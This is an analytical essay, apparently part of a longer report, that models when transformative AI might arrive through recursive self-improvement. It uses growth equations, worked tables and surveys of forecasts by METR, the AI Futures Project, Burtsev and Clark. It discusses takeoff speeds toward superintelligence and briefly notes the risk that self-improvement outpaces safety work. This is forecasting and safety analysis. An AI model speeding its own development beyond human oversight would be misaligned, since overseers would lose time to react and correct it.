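Qureshi assumes that AI will begin to drive its own improvement, and asks when this will happen, how far away transformative AI will be at that point, how fast capability will then grow and how long the growth will last. A favourable answer to one question can often make up for an unfavourable answer to another. For example, very fast growth can be enough even if transformative AI is far away, and slower growth if it is close. But growth at any speed will not bring transformative AI within ten years if it begins after that period or ends for good below the threshold.

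Three of the report's seven scenarios rely on AI research done by AI. In "New Spark", adding more computing power stops working well, and investment alone can't fix the problem. AI's own research then begins and is just strong enough to keep progress going at its old rate. Transformative AI still arrives by 2035 because AI was already close to it. "New Engine" starts from the same bottleneck, but AI's research speeds up progress, either once or continuously, so AI can start much further from being transformative. In "Dual Engine", computing power never becomes a serious bottleneck, and AI's research adds to the gains from larger training runs.

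New Spark is sustained progress. Each of the other two could be a one-time jump in pace or an explosion. Qureshi doesn't distinguish a jump from an explosion because either might be fast enough to bring transformative AI within ten years.

The remaining four scenarios don't need AI to do research. They rely on larger training runs, investment that overcomes the limits to such runs, a hybrid of language models with other methods, or a network of narrow systems that together amount to transformative AI. Qureshi sees the number of routes as a reason to give short timelines more credence. One reader replied that it is hard to say whether seven plausible scenarios add up to a likely one. The case would be stronger if the scenarios could fail independently, but all seven fail if the threshold is far enough away.

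### A worked example

The following example tests the claim with one illustrative set of numbers. A again equals 1 at onset, but it had been tripling every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use for algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate k is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1. The distance D is the factor by which A must grow to reach the threshold.

In the sustained case A keeps tripling. A jump in pace makes growth three times as fast, so A rises 27-fold a year, while a jump in level multiplies A by ten at onset and leaves the pace alone. The explosive case follows dA/dt = kA^1.2. In the linear case A gains k, or about 1.1, every year. In the stalled case the logarithm of A approaches the logarithm of 100, with the gap closing by the same percentage each year:

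ln A = ln 100 × (1 − e^(−kt/ln 100))

Solving each equation for the time at which A equals D gives these results.

| Shape | Years to reach D | D = 30 | D = 1,000 | D = 1,000,000 | Largest D within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | ln D / k | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 59,000 |
| Pace tripled | ln D / 3k | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 206 trillion |
| Tenfold jump in level | ln(D/10) / k | 1.0 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 590,000 |
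| Explosive (p = 1.2) | (1 − D^(−0.2)) / 0.2k | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | no limit |
| Linear | (D − 1) / k | 26 | 909 | about 900,000 | 12 |
| Stalled | −(ln 100 / k) × ln(1 − ln D / ln 100) | 5.6 | never | never | 65 |

Cunningham and colleagues find that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A thousandfold distance is therefore somewhat more algorithmic progress than the field made in those seven years. They also estimate that the ECI rises about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). On that estimate, the three distances correspond to roughly 22, 45 and 90 points, compared with a gap of 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

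In this example, the claim holds for distances up to about 59,000, beyond which sustained progress takes more than ten years. Linear progress takes more than ten years even at a distance of 30, and progress that stalls reaches the threshold in time only if the threshold is somewhat below the ceiling.

The explosion also trails the tripled pace until A reaches about 1.3 million, less than four months before the explosion's vertical asymptote. Both start from the same earlier rate, but the jump triples it at once, while the explosion speeds up gradually. A reaches 1,000 about 16 months sooner with the jump. A jump can therefore bring transformative AI sooner, even though an explosion would eventually go much further. A ceiling on efficiency would stop both, and could lie well below 206 trillion.

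How long the explosion lasts matters as much as its speed. If it ends after three years, when A is about 217, and A goes back to tripling annually, A reaches a million 10.7 years after the start. That is less than two years sooner than with no explosion. If the explosion lasts one more year, A reaches a million after 7.0 years. Most of the advantage comes near the end of an explosion, so one that ends early may barely change the date.

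The earlier pace matters too. If chips and algorithms together raised capability tenfold a year instead of threefold, sustained progress would produce a millionfold increase in six years. All of these times are counted from the start of recursive self-improvement, so any delay before then leaves less of the ten years.

### A forecast without an explosion

A more detailed model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), supports the same claim. Thomas Kwa deliberately excludes the assumptions that most easily produce an explosion. His model assumes that AI never fully automates AI research, that tasks can't substitute for one another, and that progress can't accelerate indefinitely unless outside inputs do.

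The model extends Jones's equation. If S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, then

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining task has a hundred times as many people available. Research speeds up much less, because α is small. If α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, progress is only about 2.5 times as fast. The automated share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% without reaching it.

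In the simulations, efficiency grows fivefold a year at first and less than exponentially after that. It still rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035 in most runs. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and Kwa considers the result clearly transformative. If automation spreads slowly, that alone delays the date past 2036 only if efficiency must grow more than 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. If difficulty rises steeply, with β at 0.9, the date is still 2034.

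These dates deserve less weight than the broad result. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, chose most of the parameters by educated guesswork and couldn't test it against earlier years because AI did too little research then. The model also relies on the number of researchers doubling and computing growing 2.6-fold every year until 2029. If either slowed sooner, AI would have to contribute more to meet the same dates. Doing 99% of AI research tasks is also a threshold for research skill, and the threshold for changing society may be different.

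### What a higher threshold costs

The effect of raising the threshold follows from the time needed to cover the distance. Each small gain dA takes dA divided by the current rate of progress, so the total time is

T(D) = ∫ dA / (dA/dt), taken from A = 1 to A = D

Raising D slightly adds one more slice to this integral, at the far end:

dT/dD = 1 / (dA/dt), evaluated at A = D

Multiplying both sides by D turns this into a statement about percentages:

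D × dT/dD = 1/g

Here g is the proportional growth rate of A at the moment it crosses the threshold. Raising the threshold by 1% therefore delays arrival by about 0.01/g years. Earlier growth affects when A reaches the original threshold, but not the extra delay.

For larger changes, g may vary along the way. The next table gives the exact delay from doubling the threshold in the worked example.

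| Shape | From 30 to 60 | From 1,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace tripled | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Explosive | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Sustained, or jump in level | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Stalled | 3.6 years | never reached |
| Linear | 27 years | 910 years |

The threshold for transformative AI matters most if progress is slow. In the explosion, raising it from 1,000 to a million delays the arrival date by only ten months. Under sustained progress, the same change delays it by 6.3 years. In a stall, even a modest change can determine whether transformative AI arrives at all.

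The time between two thresholds is also the time available to react after passing the lower one. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them, such as safety research and deliberation inside the company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes his slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. If human-level AI were at 1,000 and superintelligence at a million, the explosion's ten months and the sustained path's six years would both count as moderate, so Bostrom's labels don't identify the shape of progress.

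### Burtsev's reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares a lower and a higher threshold in a model where progress gets harder as capability approaches a limit. Capability measures how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. Burtsev puts human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

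The model borrows an idea from epidemiology. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev's reproduction number measures whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round of development:

R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further improvement gets harder. Small gains grow from one round to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

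R is similar to the returns to research. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware in Jones's equation, and none of the gain is lost along the way, λ replaces χa, β replaces σ, and R is λ/β. Burtsev, however, lets R change as AI advances. R rises as AI's work passes through the development process more smoothly, but falls as the approaching limit makes each improvement harder. With a at 3, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 when x is near 0.2, and falls to about 0.74 at human level.

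Burtsev sets a six-month delay before an improvement affects research. This table gives the number of years from 2026 until AI crosses each threshold, and only the recursive gain differs between rows.

| Scenario | Recursive gain (a) | Human level (x = 0.5) | Years between | Superintelligence (x = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.00 | 72.00 | 96.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.35 | 52.79 | 74.13 |
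| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.90 | 11.83 | 24.73 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.40 | 2.69 | 11.08 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.50 | 0.45 | 4.95 |

In the smooth scaling row, R never exceeds 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years and human-level AI by less than three. Feedback has longer to accumulate on the way to a higher threshold, and it saves the most time where progress would otherwise have been slowest.

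Only in the temporary takeoff does the answer to the ten-year question depend on how transformative AI is defined. Human-level AI arrives within ten years, but superintelligence arrives slightly too late. R is still about 1.5 when AI reaches human level, but has fallen to 0.6 by the time it reaches superintelligence. In the rapid transition, R is still 1.5 at superintelligence, so AI crosses both thresholds while gains are growing.

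The waits in the top row are long because of the threshold rule. Without feedback, x rises at a rate of (1 − x)²/24 a year, so moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about one year to the wait, while moving it from 0.80 to 0.81 adds more than six.

In a second set of simulations, the threshold can also change which conditions look fastest. One simulation has rival blocs that put 20% more effort into research than in the reference case, but their improvements take a year to feed back into research. Another has developers who put in 20% less effort than in the reference case but share improvements freely, and the delay is six months. The rivals reach human-level AI first, in 9.0 years versus 9.8, but the developers who share reach superintelligence first, in 12.6 years versus 13.4. The order changes because the benefit of sharing builds up over successive rounds of improvement, while extra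 effort helps from the start.

A shortage of computing power can also delay superintelligence without delaying human-level AI. Burtsev assumes for illustration that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the hardware available when the software reaches human level can supply twice the computing power that human-level AI needs, the shortage delays only superintelligence. If it can supply only three quarters of that need, the shortage delays both.

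These times are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year starting point to match surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and nobody has directly measured the recursive gain or the hardening rate. The two threshold positions are also illustrative. The model is most useful for comparing rows, which shows that the threshold has a very large effect when feedback is weak and a smaller one when it is strong.

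### Where definitions put the threshold

Most definitions of transformative AI compare it with people, and no agreed definition gives the distance to it as a multiple of A. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, including these four.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
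| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two milestones require ability in one field, while the others require ability in almost every field. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model converts research ability into general ability very roughly.

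One of its forecasters gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years. The same forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. If it arrives then, superintelligence would have about four and a half years to follow before the ten-year period ends in December 2036. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that the Automated Coder will arrive soon but much less confident that superintelligence will.

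Small changes in wording can shift forecasts more than any of these differences. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 when the question asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it asked when they could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a real difference in how far away the two milestones are is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. The gap suggests that many respondents hadn't settled on a threshold, or that the second question made them think about adoption as well as ability.

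Transformative AI is defined by what AI could do to society. This threshold might be lower than human-level AI, because systems much better than people at some tasks could change the economy while still lacking other human skills. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses a model in which, under many settings, AI substantially transforms the world before it fully reaches human level.

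Revenue is a rough measure of the economic threshold. In December 2025 AI Futures Project estimated that a leading AI company earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. It is unclear how much revenue should count as transformative, but the choice matters little while growth is this fast. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only about 20 months. This growth rate may not last, since earlier technology industries that grew quickly all levelled off eventually, and the threshold matters much more once growth slows.

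AI's effects on the economy are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These answers reflect adoption, which can lag well behind AI's capabilities, but they give little support to the idea that current systems are close to the economic threshold.

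### Fast progress in the wrong skills

All the calculations so far use one number for capability. But Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow capabilities used in AI research are likely to accelerate before broad ones. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Larger training runs might therefore produce AI that surpasses people at improving algorithms, but not at practical work for which little data exists.

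The narrow group may include much more than AI research, because software, games and much of mathematics also have answers that a computer can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI solves long-standing mathematical puzzles and computational chemistry yields new materials, while messier fields change slowly. Whether that counts as transformative depends on whether the threshold requires progress across the whole economy.

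The gap already appears within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tests. Its author had expected a gap of about four times, and considers one of well over a hundred plausible. If both horizons doubled every four months, the horizon on METR's tests would trail by about 17 months with a 20-fold gap and about 27 months with a hundredfold gap. The delay could be longer outside software, because ordinary work there may be harder to check than even METR's tests.

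To include this gap in the worked example, suppose that broad capability equals the square root of A. A thousandfold rise in broad capability then requires a millionfold rise in A. Sustained progress takes 12.6 years instead of 6.3, which exceeds the ten-year limit, while the explosion takes 4.3 years instead of 3.4. A constant gap of this kind delays broad capability but doesn't stop it from accelerating along with A.

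The result is different if A contributes less and less to broad capability as it grows. Suppose instead that

broad capability = 100A / (A + 99)

Broad capability starts at 1 and at first rises almost in proportion to A, but it can never exceed 100, perhaps because nobody has enough data on the remaining kinds of work. The explosion in A pushes it past 30 after 2.4 years, but it never reaches 1,000, even though A grows without limit. A laboratory could therefore see explosive progress in its own research and still not produce transformative AI.

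Such a ceiling may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to score well on benchmarks might discover how models can learn from very few examples or keep learning after release. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But they also think AI may be worse at finding such breakthroughs than at making measurable improvements to existing methods.

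In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists reviewed the ways an acceleration might fizzle out or stay confined to research skills. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these and concluded that an extended, rapid acceleration remained possible.

### Why a model can give almost any date

Qureshi planned to include a simple numerical model but gave up on it. She told a reader who wanted quantitative forecasts that her first attempt was "wildly sensitive" to small changes in each parameter and didn't feel useful.

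The worked example shows how this can happen. The next table varies only the growth exponent p and keeps outside inputs and the starting pace fixed.

| p | Years to reach 30 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 13.6 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 27.1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Existing measurements can't reliably distinguish these values of p, so at a distance of a million, the estimate ranges from about four years to almost seventy.

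The same problem affects much more elaborate models. The AI Futures Project model has 33 parameters. METR reports that one of them, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model doesn't use this parameter because it is based on software efficiency instead of the time horizon.

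The value of p matters much less when the threshold is close. At all five values of p, a thirtyfold gain takes at most four and a half years from onset, so someone who thinks transformative AI requires about that much improvement can expect a short timeline without knowing p precisely. If it requires a millionfold gain, even the difference between p = 1 and p = 1.1 determines whether it arrives within ten years.

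## How much the start date matters

If recursive self-improvement begins later, AI has less of the ten years to speed up its own development. But people keep improving AI in the meantime, so less progress remains to be made when self-improvement begins. How much a delay matters depends on which effect is larger.

### The cost of a year's delay

Let G be the factor by which A must grow from today's level to reach the threshold, g₀ the ordinary growth rate of A, and s the number of years until onset. By onset, A has grown by a factor of e^(g₀s), so the distance left is G e^(−g₀s). If T(D) is the time it takes to cover a distance D after onset, the total wait for transformative AI is

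s + T(G e^(−g₀s))

A small delay in onset adds its own length to the first term. It also shortens the remaining distance. Lowering a threshold by 1% saves 0.01/g years, where g is the growth rate of A as it crosses the threshold, so each year of delay saves about g₀/g years in the second term. The net cost is

years lost per year of delay = 1 − g₀/g

If the pace after onset is constant, g is that pace. Under sustained progress the two rates are equal, so delaying onset does not change when A reaches the threshold. If onset triples the pace, each year of delay postpones that date by two thirds of a year. Delaying a one-time jump in level also leaves the date unchanged, provided that the jump comes before A reaches the threshold, because it brings the same head start whenever it happens.

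An explosion is more sensitive to the start date. In the worked example, A triples every year before onset, and the explosion (p = 1.2) begins at that same pace whenever it starts. With a remaining distance of 1,000, A is growing about four times as fast when it reaches the threshold as it was before onset, so starting a year later delays the threshold by about 0.75 years. With a remaining distance of a million, the delay is about 0.94 years.

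The table gives the wait from today in years.

| Threshold (multiple of today's A) | After onset | Onset now | Onset in 2 years | Onset in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Sustained | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | Pace tripled | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | Explosive | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | Sustained | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Pace tripled | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Explosive | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

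At a threshold of 1,000, ordinary progress is enough for a short timeline, however late self-improvement begins. At a threshold of a million, a short timeline requires self-improvement to begin within 8.7 years if it triples the pace of progress, but within 6.7 years if it starts an explosion, because an explosion takes time to gather speed.

All of this assumes that ordinary progress continues. If it has already stopped, g₀ is zero and each year of delay in onset sets later progress back a full year. Qureshi's "New Spark" and "New Engine" scenarios, where larger training runs stop working long before AI takes over the research, come close to this. If ordinary progress has only slowed to half its old pace, and onset then brings three times the old pace, a one-year delay sets later progress back ten months.

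The formula gives a negative value when progress is slower after onset than before, meaning that a later onset brings transformative AI sooner. Suppose the threshold is 30 times today's level and progress turns linear at onset. Transformative AI then arrives in 26 years if onset is now, but in nine if onset is a year from now, because A has another year of exponential growth first. Recursive self-improvement wouldn't cause such a slowdown, so the example is no reason to want a later onset. But it does show that the date when growth turns linear can matter a great deal.

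### When the start depends on capability

AI can't contribute much to research until it is capable enough, so the start of recursive self-improvement probably depends more on AI reaching a certain level of capability than on the date. If so, the reason for a late start matters.

Suppose onset comes when A reaches 10 times today's level, and transformative AI arrives when A reaches 1,000 times today's level. If A triples every year before onset and grows 27-fold a year afterward, onset comes 2.1 years from now and transformative AI 3.5 years from now. If A instead has to reach 30 times today's level before AI is useful for research, onset comes a year later, but transformative AI arrives only eight months later, as the formula predicts.

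If onset is late because ordinary progress has slowed, it delays transformative AI by more. With A growing 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, onset comes after 4.2 years and transformative AI after 5.6. Both are 2.1 years later than before, because the distance from onset to the threshold for transformative AI hasn't changed.

Deliberate slowdowns differ in the same way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. If AI triples the pace of AI research, banning AI from that research for a year, while people continued at the old pace, would delay transformative AI by eight months. Stopping all AI development for a year would delay it by the full year.

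With a capability trigger, transformative AI could also arrive before recursive self-improvement begins. If the transformative threshold were five times today's level and self-improvement began at ten times, A would cross the threshold after a year and a half. The shape of progress after self-improvement began would not affect that date, but it would still determine how soon much more powerful systems followed.

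Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives artificial general intelligence, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It bases this forecast mainly on extending existing trends, and cites recursive self-improvement as a reason the date might be earlier. How fast self-improvement would go is "one of the biggest blank spots" in the author's model.

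AI already seems to be changing the pace of progress at one leading laboratory. Transformative AI can therefore come before recursive self-improvement begins only if the threshold for transformative AI is very close, or if "onset" means something much stronger than a noticeable contribution from AI.

### Dating a gradual start

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence and the source of the estimate that progress at the company has about doubled. The date of the change is harder to establish than its size. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

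The trend bends in October 2025, but recursive self-improvement probably didn't begin then. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other laboratories' models.

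The date also depends on what counts as noticeable. The AI Futures Project estimated from METR's findings that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and in some of its calculations assumed 1.2 times for May. If the extra pace (0.2 in May, 0.7 in November) grew exponentially, it doubled every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI was making progress 10% faster by about the end of January 2026 and 50% faster by late September, and will make it twice as fast by about the end of December. Any of these thresholds is a reasonable definition of onset, but the first and last dates are eleven months apart.

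Better access doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive internal data, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

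A single strong model can also look like the start of an acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model might have had more training compute than the trend for Anthropic's models would predict. If so, progress would fall back towards a slower pace with later models. METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

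Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though it is still useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. Forecasters usually choose a more sharply defined milestone instead.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This comes much later than the onset of recursive self-improvement, because AI can noticeably speed up research while people still write or check some of the code.

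When the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
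|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are close together, but the late ones are forty years apart. Over about eight months, Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from roughly four years to fifteen months.

In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, so its date depends on how fast effective compute grows. That level is hard to determine. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The August version adds two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

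Lifland and colleagues also give a simple version of the uplift method. If u is the uplift, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially, so

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((u at the milestone − 1) / (u today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The first row below shows this forecast, and each later row changes one input.

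| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | March 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Raising the milestone from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, while making the doubling time twice as long adds almost two years. But the doubling time is poorly known. Anthropic's staff surveys imply about two months, or 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

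The three methods gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence because one person chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to confirm their existing views might have influenced their choices.

### From the Automated Coder to later milestones

Once AI can do all the coding, the pace of research in the model depends mainly on computing power for experiments and on research taste, the skill of choosing informative experiments. Lifland estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. The model assumes that AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so effective compute grows faster. In the model, this loop leads first to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace the human researchers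 too, then to expert-level AI, and finally to superintelligence.

The August version also makes the company train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This lengthens the generation time and makes very fast progress between milestones less likely.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the model leaves out AI's work on chip design and production, so Lifland shortens the time between milestones. Halstead caps the gap between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations. But in a quarter of them Halstead also sets a minimum of six months, in case some steps have to happen in order. The model gave a nearly 90% probability that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2035, which Halstead thought was overconfident and reduced to 80%.

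An early date for one milestone doesn't guarantee an early date for the next. A forecaster commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* predicted an earlier date than Lifland did for the Automated Coder but a later one for expert-level AI. All the August forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government or industry slowdown would make the dates later.

### The November revision

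METR's report changed these forecasts more than anything else had that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

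The model had not predicted the evidence well. With Kokotajlo's August settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulations that matched this figure, and the median date in those was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May made the median later.

Their other methods give dates as late as mid-2028. One extends the recent, faster improvement in research taste in a straight line and reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, even if automation brings no further acceleration. On that calculation, an explosion would only bring the date forward. Extending self-reported productivity gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so an error in METR's findings or Anthropic's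 records could affect several of them at once.

The forecasts have changed quickly, which is a reason to treat them with caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, the scenario's one-year rise to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. By November they estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons use different measures, so both could be right, but the forecast depends heavily on which measure is used.

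Mowshowitz thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher is somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI's staff use AI to argue that progress is slower than forecast. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew, by Naam's account, far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns well-defined tasks at a different company. But an AI that replaces all human researchers must also handle the messy work Naam describes, so these data are a good reason to give the later dates more weight.

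### Clark's forecast

Jack Clark's forecast of at least 60% by the end of 2028 is for another milestone, AI research with no human involvement. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) defines this as an AI system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor autonomously. The definition requires only the ability, so a company could meet it while choosing to keep people involved.

The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a second figure, 30% by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, the two figures imply about a 43% chance of reaching the milestone in 2028 if it hasn't been reached earlier. Clark bases the forecast mainly on public benchmark trends and doesn't derive the percentages from a model. The forecast was published in May and was close to the AI Futures Project's view at the time, although Clark's milestone is harder to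 reach than the Automated Coder. On a similar timeline, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

None of these dates is a forecast of when recursive self-improvement begins, so starting from one of them and adding the time from onset to transformative AI would count part of the progress twice.

### Start date, threshold or shape

The worked example roughly compares how much each source of uncertainty matters. In the baseline, onset is now and the threshold is 1,000 times today's level. The table shows how much later transformative AI arrives if onset comes in four years instead, and how much later it arrives if the threshold is a million times today's level instead.

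| Before onset | After onset | Delay from a later onset | Delay from a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | Sustained | None | 6.3 years |
| Ordinary progress | Pace tripled | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Ordinary progress | Explosive | 2.4 years | 10 months |
| No progress | Pace tripled | 4 years | 2.1 years |
| No progress | Explosive | 4 years | 10 months |

The threshold matters most if progress is merely sustained. The start date matters more if recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion, and more still if nothing else is driving progress. If the pace triples, the two matter about equally, though a wider range of values for either would change which matters more.

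The shape of progress can matter more than either the start date or the threshold. With a start now and a threshold of 1,000, the dates for reaching the threshold under a tripled pace, an explosion and sustained progress are within about four years of each other, but linear progress takes about 900 years. If linear or stalled progress is a serious possibility, it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the date. If it isn't, the shape matters less when the start is later. With a start in four years, the dates for the three faster shapes are only 18 months apart.

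The start date was a very large source of uncertainty in the August forecasts, because Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would come after October 2070. METR's findings reduce that uncertainty if the start is defined as a noticeable change of pace. The possible dates for Anthropic then differ by about a year, which would shift the arrival date by eight or nine months if the pace tripled or if an explosion reached a threshold of 1,000.

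Agreeing on a definition of transformative AI would remove some of the remaining disagreement. Astral Codex Ten, for example, gives a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, so defining transformative AI by use rather than capability could make the forecast date a decade later. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.
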